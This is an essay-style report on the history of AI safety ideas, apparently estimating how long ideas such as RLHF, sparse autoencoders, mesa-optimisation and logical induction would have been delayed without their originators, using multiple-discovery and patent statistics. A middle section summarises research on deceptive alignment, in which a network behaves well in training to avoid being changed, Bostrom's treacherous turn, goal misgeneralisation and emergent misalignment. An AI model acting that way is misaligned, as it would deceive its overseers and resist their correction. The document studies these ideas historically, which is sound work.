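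Before TAMER, researchers had trained robotic dogs with the clicker method that animal trainers use, and had let users of an online community reward a software agent called Cobot. Cobot's designers fed people's approval directly into an ordinary learning algorithm, whereas a TAMER agent models the trainer and can keep using the model after the trainer has left.

In a separate line of work, researchers asked people to compare behaviours rather than score them. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz et al., 2012) gave the approach a formal framework. A preliminary survey with the same main title, by Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013), already describes several competing algorithms. In the one from Riad Akrour's group, an expert watches two performances by a robot and picks the better one. The program looks for a scoring function that agrees with the expert's choices, searches for behaviour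 that scores higher, and shows the expert the result. Aaron Wilson's group compared short stretches of behaviour instead of whole performances, but tested the method with simulated answers rather than real people.

In June 2017 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published the paper that most people now cite, with Dario Amodei, three researchers at DeepMind and one other co-author. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict a reward for each moment of a clip, and a second network learned to behave in ways that earned high predicted rewards. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

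P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If two clips have predicted total rewards of 3 and 2, for example, people should prefer the first about 73% of the time. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until the probabilities fit people's answers.

Contractors needed between 30 minutes and five hours to teach the system most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games in the study. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour, although nobody knew how to write a formula to reward it. The contractors kept answering while the program learned, which stopped it from exploiting mistakes in the predicted reward. Specification gaming can return in this form because a learned reward only approximates what people want.

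Christiano and his co-authors wrote that they followed the same basic approach as Akrour's group, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed Wilson's. They presented the scale as new. Akrour's group had worked on small problems and continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom, using hand-designed features. The 2017 system handled simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom and learned Atari games from the screen. Short clips also meant each answer took much less time, so the team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, also describes the work as an extension of earlier preference-based methods.

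Scaling up the method was also nearly a multiple. In September 2017, *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) combined the 2009 method with deep neural networks. After fifteen minutes of feedback, its program played Atari's Bowling better than the human trainers, and it ran on a laptop. The paper cited Christiano's as similar, but pointed out that Christiano's method needed around ten million simulator steps while people were giving feedback, compared with a few thousand for *Deep TAMER*. Three months is a short time to read a paper, design an alternative, run it and write it up, so the project probably began before Christiano's paper appeared, and a weight of 0.7 seems fair.

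*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, by Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), shows that the older line of work was still active too. They submitted it in December 2016, six months before Christiano's paper appeared. The published version lists reward hacking first among the problems the approach should solve, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That citation may have been added in the November 2017 revision, so it is unclear whether these researchers had connected their method with the safety literature before Christiano did.

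If Christiano had never worked on the problem, the basic method would still have been in print, and somebody would have scaled up a version of it by the end of 2017. The 2017 estimate depends on Deep TAMER, which used a person's approval of individual actions rather than comparisons. The paper's method was therefore only modestly original, and its influence came from later work by some of the same people.

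### Would chatbots have had it anyway?

The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) stuck once researchers applied the method to language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method from TAMER through the 2017 paper to a 2019 experiment on language models. Summarisation came next, then InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions, and ChatGPT in November 2022. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in data collection.

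In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) described what he thought would have happened without his team's work on RLHF. He was answering people in AI safety who believed that the work had done harm by making AI products more useful and so speeding up a dangerous race. His main counterfactual claim was that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". He argued that his team did it before it mattered much commercially, and that someone else would have done it once it did. If people had not adopted RLHF, he thought, it would most likely have been because cruder alternatives worked just as well.

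He made what he called wild guesses about the size of his own contribution. His work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 may have sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought this put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate the field, but not the top ten.

Christiano's history of the project gives some reason to doubt that the idea was obvious at the time. He first wrote about it in 2015, and until 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. In mid-2017 he built a language-model prototype with Alec Radford, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. The first full project on language models, under Geoffrey Irving, took until 2019. Irving had been more convinced than Christiano that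 language was the right place to try the idea.

One commenter objected that no other capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The commenter put the gap between the two releases at a year and a half, but GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so it was nearer two and a half years, which makes the objection somewhat stronger.

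Christiano replied that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have done this or something equally good anyway. The commenter was not convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had persuaded him it would speed up commercial AI. RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano would be much better evidence.

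That test is hard to pass. Lambert's history includes two other systems from 2022, GopherCite and Sparrow, which DeepMind built before ChatGPT came out, so the commenter was wrong that nobody else had an RLHF system. But three DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and Irving had since moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. Amodei, another of the paper's co-authors, had left to lead Anthropic. The work at the three laboratories therefore counts as one discovery that spread as people changed jobs. Examples from after November 2022 can't show independent discovery either, because ChatGPT was public by then.

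The two sides also disagreed about whether RLHF had a good substitute. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained by supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples of good dialogue, would have had a similar effect on the public. The commenter pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users in early 2023 and reportedly had no RLHF. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, since it repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not. One product isn't enough evidence to decide between these explanations, especially when outsiders are guessing how Microsoft trained it.

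Later experience favours the commenter on this point. Lambert reports that many papers after ChatGPT offered cheaper approximations through limited supervised training, but that RLHF and related methods repeatedly proved hard to do without. This weakens the idea that RLHF hardly mattered, but it supports Christiano's other claim. If the substitutes were worse, companies would have had a strong reason to look for something better, and they could have found TAMER and the preference literature. The record therefore supports "sooner or later" fairly well, but offers little evidence about "a few days". A delay of a year or two for language models seems quite possible, given how long the one team that believed in the idea took to make it work.

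*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* also drew the objection that Christiano's contribution must have been neutral if other people would have done the work anyway. He answered that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters a lot, and that this is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. He added that the objection's reasoning would make scaling up language models neutral too. His answer is right, but it applies to harm as well as benefit. If RLHF came early enough to help safety research, it may also have come early enough to help everyone else.

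### Two papers three weeks apart

Researchers who want to know what a neural network is computing run into an awkward fact, which is that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover these directions. It learns to rebuild the activity of the original network from a long list of candidate directions, while paying a penalty for using many of them at once. In symbols, it minimises

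‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|,

where x is the activity, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is how strongly the autoencoder uses direction i, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose two neurons represent three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart. One concept produces an activity of −0.5 in the first neuron and 0.87 in the second. Describing this activity neuron by neuron takes two numbers whose sizes add up to 1.37, while describing it with the three directions takes only a single 1. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder towards the concepts rather than the individual neurons.

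In mid-September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and three colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. About three weeks later, a large team at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. Going by the dates alone, this is as clear a case of multiple discovery as that of Le Bel and van 't Hoff.

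A year earlier, in September 2022, Anthropic's interpretability team published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which explained how superposition could arise and suggested recovering the hidden directions as one way to deal with it. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on trying sparse autoencoders on artificial data and, more tentatively, on a small language model. Sharkey then became one of Cunningham's co-authors. Bricken's team acknowledged in its paper's introduction that the interim reports were independent investigations of the approach, made in response to *Toy Models*.

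The independence weight for Cunningham's work depends on what one removes. If Bricken's team had never written the 2023 paper, the weight would be 1, because Cunningham's group finished first and nothing about the method would have been missing. If Anthropic had never had an interpretability team, *Toy Models*, which prompted Cunningham's group, would not have existed either, and the weight falls to about 0.3. The two papers came out so close together partly because both groups had started from *Toy Models*.

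A much less famous paper is better evidence that the idea was replaceable. In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun described a transformer's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They used an older method than the autoencoder, but the central idea is the same, and *Toy Models* could not have influenced them, because it came out later. In 1996 Olshausen and David Field had used the same principle, sparse coding, to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. So the idea could reach language models from neuroscience without going through the AI safety community. Someone who searched only for "superposition" would miss the 2021 paper, because the older literature calls the method "dictionary learning".

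### Networks with goals of their own

Training adjusts a network until it does well on its training examples. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and three colleagues asked what would follow if the resulting network itself searched for ways to reach a goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser. Because training checks only what the network does, the network's goal might match the intended one on the training examples and differ from it elsewhere. They also described how a capable network with a different goal might behave well during training to avoid being changed, which they called deceptive alignment.

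Their argument combines several claims with quite different histories. One of them, that a trained network can contain a learning process of its own, was already well established. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter and two colleagues trained a network by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting its connections, and then froze the connections. The frozen network could still learn new mathematical functions from examples, because it stored what it learned in its changing activity. In November 2016 one team from OpenAI and Berkeley and another from DeepMind, publishing about a week apart, showed the same for reinforcement learning. Their networks learned from experience how to balance trying new options against sticking with good ones. This part of the idea had therefore been discovered independently more than once long before 2019.

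Evolutionary psychologists had already made the second claim, that selection for one thing can produce creatures that want another. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote in the early 1990s that organisms are better described as executing adaptations than as maximising fitness. Natural selection favoured people who had children, but it gave them appetites rather than a wish for descendants, and people later invented contraception. Hubinger's group used the same comparison. Yudkowsky had applied it to machines some years earlier, under the name "optimization daemons", so the group's general worry was not new within the AI safety community either.

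Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had already described a similar deception, which he called a treacherous turn, in which a weak system cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. The 2019 paper applied this idea to ordinary training and analyzed when training would produce such a network and why further training might then fail to remove the problem. That analysis seems to be new, as does the vocabulary for discussing the network's goal separately from the goal its designers wrote down. Nobody outside the circle around Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano is known to have produced the analysis independently, so it appears to have been found only once, though it is recent.

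Later experiments do not change this conclusion. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and three colleagues trained a program on a platform game in which a coin always sat at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program usually ran past it to the end. It could still avoid obstacles, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin. The same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported on a program that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program kept following and collected penalties.

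Both groups knew the 2019 paper and designed their tests with its question in mind, so they get 0 for the general claim. Shah's group did separate the observation from the theory by defining goal misgeneralisation through behaviour alone. A program can learn the wrong goal in this sense without containing any internal search, so the coin experiment does not show that mesa-optimisers exist.

Other researchers had described the observation in their own words. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected cases in which a network relied on a clue that happened to work in training. An image classifier, for example, may recognise cows by the grass they stand on and then fail with a cow on a beach. They compared this with an experiment on rats that seemed to tell two colours of paint apart by sight but were smelling the difference. They started from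 psychology and computer vision, so a weight of 1 seems fair, but they were writing about the clues a network uses rather than the goals it pursues. Their paper would lead a reader to expect the program to miss the coin, but would give no particular reason to worry that a network might hide its goal.

The author lists show how small the community is. Sharkey co-wrote both the coin paper and the sparse autoencoder paper. Of Hubinger's co-authors, Joar Skalse later led the work on when a proxy reward is hackable, and Scott Garrabrant had already led the work that is probably the best candidate in AI safety for an idea found only once.

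### Testing a claimed singleton

When Wentworth asked for discoveries that nobody else was close to making, one contributor to the discussion suggested logical induction, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in September 2016.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. It therefore requires the probability that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 to be 0 or 1, although 10% is a sensible estimate for anyone who hasn't computed the digit.

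Garrabrant's group imagined a market in shares of mathematical statements. Each share pays out 1 if its statement turns out to be true, and its price, between 0 and 1, serves as the statement's probability. Traders can follow any rule that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 30% for a sequence in which only about 10% of the digits are 7s, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling every time. Prices that meet the criterion must therefore eventually settle near 10%. The group proved that such prices exist and that a computer can calculate them, though far too slowly for practical use.

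The contributor had first assumed that the result must be trivial or wrong, because any computable way of assigning probabilities seems to fail on statements that refer to it. One such statement is that its own price today is below 0.5. If the price is below 0.5, the statement is true and traders should buy. Otherwise, it is false and they should sell. The criterion avoids this contradiction by requiring traders to change their orders smoothly as the price changes. The price then settles so close to 0.5 that nobody can profit from knowing which side it is on.

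The contributor's best judgement was that nobody else had been close. There are three ways to check a claim like this, but none is conclusive.

An honest and thorough prior-work section names a paper's nearest competitors, and the contributor thought this paper's was fairly thorough. Among the relevant earlier work, the contributor mentioned Bruno de Finetti's account of probability as fair betting odds, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's account of it as a game between a gambler and a forecaster, and a scattered literature on combining experts' predictions. The contributor also named several people at or near Garrabrant's institute, including Yudkowsky and Christiano. They were trying to solve the same problem, so one of them might have found the answer if Garrabrant hadn't. The claim that "nobody else was close" is more plausible if it means nobody outside that group.

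**Searching under other fields' terms.** Philosophers discuss the problem as "logical omniscience", and in 1967 one of them, Ian Hacking, proposed loosening the usual rules to deal with it. I. J. Good, whose remark about the last invention Omohundro quoted, wrote about "dynamic" probabilities that change through thinking alone, as when a chess player analyses a position without seeing any new move. So other people had long known about the question. The idea closest to the answer has another name, "defensive forecasting", which Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005.

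Their argument is short. A forecaster names a price p for a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. A gambler then buys S(p) tickets, where a negative number means selling, and S changes smoothly with the price. If y is the payout, the gambler's profit is

S(p) × (y − p).

If the gambler would buy nothing at some price, the forecaster names that price and the profit is zero. If the gambler would buy at every price, the forecaster names 1, because a ticket that costs 1 can never make money. If the gambler would sell at every price, the forecaster names 0, because selling for nothing can't make money either. One of these cases must apply, since S changes smoothly and cannot get from buying to selling without passing through zero.

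Garrabrant's group used the same kind of step on a much bigger problem. They had to defeat all quick traders at once, across many statements whose truth depends on one another, while limiting how much each trader could lose. This required a more general theorem about smooth functions. The mechanism was therefore available eleven years earlier, in research on forecasting rather than logic, but it seems nobody both knew such methods and wanted probabilities for unproved theorems.

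If the idea was easy to find, someone who never read the paper should have reached it since. This check works badly for a famous result, because publication stops some people from finding it independently. It works better for logical induction, since few people outside the AI safety community seem to have taken it up, and most forecasters and philosophers had no reason to stop looking.

The nearest candidate is probably "outcome indistinguishability", which Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues introduced in 2021 for predictions about people, such as the chance that a patient recovers. It requires that no quick test can tell the predicted outcomes from the real ones, much like requiring that no quick trader can beat a market. The idea came from cryptography and research on fairness. But it deals with uncertainty about the world, not about whether a theorem is true.

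Logical induction has gone ten years without a rediscovery, which is decent evidence that the full result was hard to find or that hardly anyone wanted it. These explanations are hard to separate, and they reflect differently on the originators. The criterion and its proof probably count as a singleton, though colleagues were working on the same problem and many people discovered the question itself independently.

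### Is machine learning full of multiples?

Some people in AI safety suspect that machine learning has entered a period of frequent multiple discovery. They reason that researchers in a crowded field tend to pursue the most obvious ideas first, so a researcher who wants to make a difference should work on less obvious ones. Someone who held this view tested it by plotting Wikipedia's list of multiple discoveries over time. The number rose with population and showed no distinct periods, which the person acknowledged was inconclusive. The list is also poorly suited to this test, because its editors have had centuries to notice older cases, such as Newton and Leibniz both inventing calculus, but only a few years to notice similar machine learning papers.

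In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported, in *Emergent Misalignment*, that training a language model to write insecure code also made it give hostile answers to unrelated questions. In June two groups published explanations within about two weeks of each other. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found a direction inside such models that controlled the misbehaviour, and a team at OpenAI found one using sparse autoencoders. If either group had stopped work, the field would have had the explanation from the other within days, but neither would have had anything to explain if Betley's group had not published.

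The same thing happened with the sparse autoencoder papers. A surprising result appears, several groups see it on the same day, and those with similar tools finish follow-up papers at about the same time. These near-simultaneous papers show that the follow-up work was replaceable, but not that the first result was. Counting them without accounting for this will make the field's original ideas look more inevitable than they were.

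Imitation can also look like independent rediscovery. Lambert devotes a chapter to direct alignment algorithms, which learn from people's comparisons without building a separate reward model, and describes the whole family as downstream of one 2023 method, Direct Preference Optimization. Most of the variants would therefore get a weight of 0 for the central idea, even if they look similar and came out close together.

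Nobody seems to have published a count of duplicated AI safety papers for 2025 or 2026, so claims that duplication is rising rest on anecdotes like these. Bikard's measures would suit recent work much better than the early essays, because nearly every paper now has an exact posting date and a reference list. Anyone applying them would also need to record the earlier result, if any, that prompted both groups' work. Pairs that share such a result would indicate how crowded the field is, and only the remaining pairs would be evidence about whether its starting points were hard to replace.

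## Estimating how long the idea would have been delayed

Nobody has counted how often AI safety researchers duplicate one another's ideas, so an estimate of the delay has to start with duplication rates measured in other fields. The published rates differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because researchers have defined "the same discovery" differently.

### How often scientists find the same thing

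In spring 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. According to Clancy, 63% said that at least once another scientist had published their result before they could, and 16% said it had happened more than once. These figures don't give the risk for a single project, because a career can contain dozens. Hagstrom also asked how worried they were about this happening to their current research, and 1.2% answered that it already had. Clancy supposes that people were on average halfway through their projects, which makes the chance over a whole project about 2.5%. That may be a little low, because anyone who had been beaten to a result and dropped the project would have been answering about a new one.

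Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, leave better records. Journals require them to upload each new structure to a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein looked for cases in which a second team had uploaded the same protein, or a very similar one, before the first team's structure became public. In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded an enzyme complex on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University uploaded its own version a week later. The Leiden team could not have got the structure from the archive, because Irvine's stayed secret until June.

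Hill and Stein found 1,611 races among 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, with about 5% of projects in a race. Clancy, using an earlier version of the study, reports that more than one team solved 2.9% of proteins. Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to guess the chance that a rival would publish first while their own paper was on its way to publication. They guessed 27%, but the actual figure was 3%. This counts against Merton's argument that scientists' secrecy and haste show how many rivals they have, because structural biologists, at least, overestimate the risk about ninefold.

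Clancy treats 2–3% as a yearly chance, assuming that a project takes about a year. For proteins the relevant period looks shorter, because Hill and Stein's main count includes a rival only if it had finished before the winner's structure came out, which leaves a window of two to six months. About 2.5% of the discoveries had a rival inside that window. If a rival were equally likely to finish in any month, the chance of one finishing within a year would be between 5% and 14%. That is probably too high, since several teams may start on a protein when the same new technique becomes available, and so finish around the same time. Still, the usual 2–3% seems more likely to be too low than too high for this field.

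Clancy also reviews an attempt by Painter and colleagues to detect multiples from vocabulary. They listed the technical words that first appeared in evolutionary medicine papers from 2007 onwards and that later papers reused. For 197 of the 3,488 words (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy guesses that the true rate is again about 2–3%. Most of these words came from other fields, where the concept already existed, so the "discovery" was that the concept would be useful in evolutionary medicine. Many AI safety ideas, such as Goodhart's law, also came from other fields.

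Bikard's collection of paper twins suggests a much lower rate of roughly 0.03%, based on 10,927 pairs from a database of 29.3 million papers. But a pair can enter the collection only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three later papers cite the two together in a form that Bikard's program can read. The program also misses cases where later authors credited only one of the two papers. The 0.03% is therefore a lower bound, and the twins are more useful for studying what multiples are like than for counting them. INSEAD Knowledge adds that a few years into the project, Bikard learned that several other teams had begun measuring the overlap between ideas using patents and protein archives, apparently another case of independent discovery.

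### Three rates from one patent office

Until March 2013, an American patent went to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had filed first. When two parties claimed the same invention at about the same time, three judges studied laboratory notebooks and witness statements to decide who had invented it first, a procedure called a patent interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, built a database of the interferences that ended between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares the database's 1,329 decisions with about 6.3 million patents, a rate of 0.02%.

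Clancy estimates a different rate using patent applications that examiners rejected because an older patent already covered the invention. Over about ten years, 14% of patents led to such a rejection, but many of the rejected applicants could narrow their claims and carry on. Allowing for that, he estimates that at most 8% of patents are reinvented within a decade, or about 0.8% a year. Some of the rejected applicants may have copied the earlier patent rather than reinvented it.

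The patent office keeps new applications secret for a while, so two companies can file for the same invention without knowing about each other. Neil Thompson and Jeffrey Kuhn used this to identify patent races. In IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), they report that 10–11% of all patents are in such races. This is about five hundred times the rate estimated from interferences. The share is 16% in computing and 5% in biotechnology.

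These researchers disagree less than it appears from their estimates, because they use different standards for what counts as the same invention. An interference required two parties to claim the same invention and an examiner to refer the dispute to a board, whereas an examiner can reject an application for lack of novelty when only some of its claims overlap with an earlier application. The count depends on how similar two people's ideas must be, as it does with Thomas Kuhn's pioneers of energy conservation. A base rate for an AI safety idea should therefore come from a source with a standard similar to the one used for that idea. If a loose statement of specification gaming counts as arriving at the idea, the patent races are the better comparison. If only the complete argument counts, the rate should be much lower.

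Ganguli and her colleagues also found that inventors in an interference were 1.4 to 4.0 times more likely to live in the same area than comparable pairs of inventors. Neighbours share unwritten knowledge, which is a good reason to weight people who moved in the same circles at 0.7 rather than 1.

### Why famous ideas have higher rates

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter looked for other people who had attempted each of about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found more than one effort for 105 of them. For 72, or 38% of all the inventions, more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. For example, seven people in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Potter tried to leave out derivative work, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock apparently began developing after examining a sample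 of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

The efforts behind the 38% could be decades apart, so it is not a yearly rate. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something like a transistor in 1926, and Bell Labs discovered this when it tried to patent its own in 1948. Potter counted that as a multiple description rather than a success, since Lilienfeld probably never built one. Even so, his rates are far above the 2–3% for ordinary papers, and he suspects that important problems attract more people.

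There is good evidence for this in structural biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated how many citations a protein's structure was likely to earn, using only what scientists could have known before they started work. Structures with more potential drew more competition, and scientists finished them faster and less carefully. Clancy notes that the most popular group of similar proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Hagstrom's survey also supports this: according to the abstract of *Competition in Science* (1974), scientists who published a lot and were often cited were more likely to have had their work anticipated by rivals.

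All this applies to ideas whose importance people can see beforehand. Clancy thinks the fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them and the next attempt may come much later. Potter replies that his list includes some inventions of that kind, such as electrical induction, and that multiples were still common. He calls this weak evidence because he did not compare how often multiples occurred for the two kinds of invention.

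The disagreement matters a great deal for AI safety. Many people now think it is important to ask why a machine might resist shutdown, but in 2001 the question interested a few dozen at most. Someone judging by its present fame will pick a rate near 10% a year, while someone judging by the attention it had in 2001 will pick 3% or less.

### From a yearly chance to a delay

Suppose the chance that somebody finds the idea is p in every year. The chance that nobody finds it in t years is then

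(1 − p)ᵗ.

If an idea has a 3% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody finds it within 20 years is 0.97^20, or 54%. At 2% a year, it is 67%. Clancy concludes that a random paper would probably have no replacement within two decades. But at 10% a year, a rate he supposes for important ideas, the chance that nobody finds the idea within 20 years falls to 12%. The median wait, by which time someone is as likely as not to have found the idea, is about 34 years at 2%, 23 years at 3% and under 7 years at 10%.

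Security agencies face a practical version of this calculation. An agency that finds a flaw in popular software can keep it secret and use it for spying, or tell the manufacturer so it can be fixed. Secrecy leaves the agency's own citizens exposed if a criminal or a foreign government finds the same flaw. To use invented rates, if the chance of somebody else finding it is 5% a year, the chance over three years is 14%. At 20% a year, it is 49%. An agency might reasonably accept the lower risk and refuse the higher one, so its choice depends on the rediscovery rate. People who find flaws often keep them secret, which makes the rate both important to the agency and hard to measure.

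Clancy points out that the yearly chance may not stay constant. It could rise as related knowledge fills in, or fall as researchers move on to other questions. A growing field is the simplest case. If the rediscovery rate starts at λ a year and rises continuously at a rate g, the median wait is

ln(1 + 0.693 × g / λ) / g.

With λ at 0.1 and no growth, the median wait is 6.9 years. If the rate rises by 30% a year, the wait is about 3.7 years. Growth shortens the wait even more for ideas that few people would find: with λ at 0.03, the same growth cuts it from 23 years to 7. The growth estimates assume that new researchers work on the question. If they all work in a different part of the field, the rate for this idea doesn't rise.

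### A worked example

If someone published an idea 12 years ago and three other people have stated it since, the simplest estimate of the rediscovery rate is three in 12 years, or 0.25 a year. But if nobody else has stated the idea, the same method gives a rate of zero, which would mean an infinite delay. Twelve years without a rediscovery is too little evidence for that conclusion.

The usual remedy is to start with a rough belief about the rate and let the evidence change it. A gamma prior is a convenient way to write such a belief down, because it works like a record of earlier observation. With a shape of 1 and a period of 10 years, it is as if one arrival had already turned up in 10 years, which gives a mean rate of 0.1 a year. The new evidence then simply adds to the record. Let a be 1 plus the number of later arrivals, and let b be 10 plus the number of years observed. The chance that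 nobody finds the idea within t years is

(b / (b + t))ᵃ,

and the median wait is

b × (2^(1/a) − 1).

With three fully independent rediscoveries, a is 4 and b is 22. The fourth root of 2 is about 1.19, so the median wait is 22 × 0.19, or about 4 years. If two of the three authors had probably heard something of the original, and the independence weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the weights add up to 1.2. Then a is 2.2 and the median wait doubles to about 8 years.

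| Later arrivals | Mean estimate of the yearly rate | Median wait | Chance of waiting over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 0.18 | About 4 years | 8% |
| Three, weighted down to 1.2 | 0.10 | About 8 years | 24% |
| None | 0.05 | About 22 years | 52% |

The last column matters as much as the median. Even in the middle row, where the idea would most likely have turned up within a decade, there is about a one in four chance that it would have taken more than 20 years.

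The count must include only other people who had the idea, not the originator. We are asking about this idea because the originator had it, so they would be on the list regardless of the rate at which people come up with it. Including them would cut the estimated delay for an idea that nobody else had from 22 years to 9, without any evidence for a shorter delay.

Fractional counts are a rough approximation, because the formula assumes whole arrivals. When the weights express doubt about the facts, a more careful method is to work out the answer for zero, one, two and three independent arrivals and average the results according to how likely each number is. In the example, this raises the median from 8.2 years to 8.6. The difference is larger for very long waits. The careful method gives a one in ten chance of waiting over 53 years, while fractional counts give the same chance of waiting over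 41. Fractional counts are good enough for estimating a typical delay, but they slightly understate how long the delay could have been. When a weight stands for known partial influence, neither method has much justification beyond common sense.

The starting belief matters most when there is least evidence. Suppose we keep its mean at 0.1 arrivals a year but hold it either twice as firmly (two imaginary arrivals in 20 years) or half as firmly (half an arrival in five years). With three real arrivals, the median wait stays between about 4 and 5 years. With none, it ranges from 13 to 51 years. The estimated delay for a singleton therefore depends mostly on the starting belief, and anyone who quotes it should state that belief.

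The date of a later rediscovery gives a more direct estimate. If the rediscovery was truly independent, it would have happened without the originator, so the delay would have been no longer than the time between the two. In the example, if the earliest of the three independent authors wrote five years after the original, the idea would have been delayed by at most five years. The rate is more useful when the later authors' independence is in doubt, or when the question is how replaceable such ideas usually are, because exactly when a particular person wrote was partly luck. When both estimates are available, it is worth giving both.

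### Which way the errors push

Forestalled discovery makes the delay look too long, because the years after publication contain fewer rediscoveries than they would have without the originator.

Patent law provides a way to measure this, because since 2000 the American patent office has published most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it grants the patent. Clancy reports that later applications that clashed with pending ones fell by 5–15% after this change. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2018), in *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*, likewise found that publication reduces the overlap between inventions. In a later version, *Patent Publication and Innovation*, the overlap fell between highly similar patents but rose between distant, related ones. So earlier publication seems to have prevented some duplicates while helping people in neighbouring areas.

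A fall of 5–15% is modest, and much smaller than Merton's view of singletons would require. But patents are hard to search and easy for inventors to miss, so a well-known paper probably forestalls much more than an obscure application does. Some forestalled discoveries also leave traces, which a historian who looked only for the original claim would miss. Hill and Stein studied teams whose rivals published after the teams had begun their experiments but before they had uploaded a protein structure. Many of these teams still published, but they took about 1.4 years longer than teams that were beaten at the last moment, and wrote more about what the protein does.

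One correction is to end the observation period when most of the people who could have found the idea had probably heard of it. Suppose that in the worked example nobody else stated the idea in 12 years, but it was famous after four. Only those four years are evidence about the rate, so b falls from 22 to 14, and so does the median wait in years.

The delay also looks too long when a search misses arrivals described in another field's words. Almost nobody in AI safety would have found the 2021 paper on dictionary learning or the Hertfordshire work on empowerment by searching for AI safety terms. Because the list of arrivals is short, missing even one can double the estimate.

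Searching more closely for forerunners makes an idea look easier to replace. Historians search the archives for forerunners of famous ideas but not minor ones, and Potter thought it would be hard to repeat his count for lesser inventions because hardly anyone has written about them. A famous idea therefore looks easier to replace than an obscure one that was just as easy to discover. This problem is especially strong for the two main cases in AI safety, which are good test cases precisely because many people have stated them.

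These errors don't reliably cancel out. For an obscure technical result, missed rediscoveries probably matter most and make the estimated delay too long. For a celebrated argument, close searching and a generous definition of rediscovery may well outweigh them and make the estimate too short.

### Scientific communities cut off from each other

When a closed border keeps two scientific communities from hearing about each other's results, scientists on one side rarely drop a problem because the other side has solved it. If ideas were close to inevitable, the two communities should keep finding the same things.

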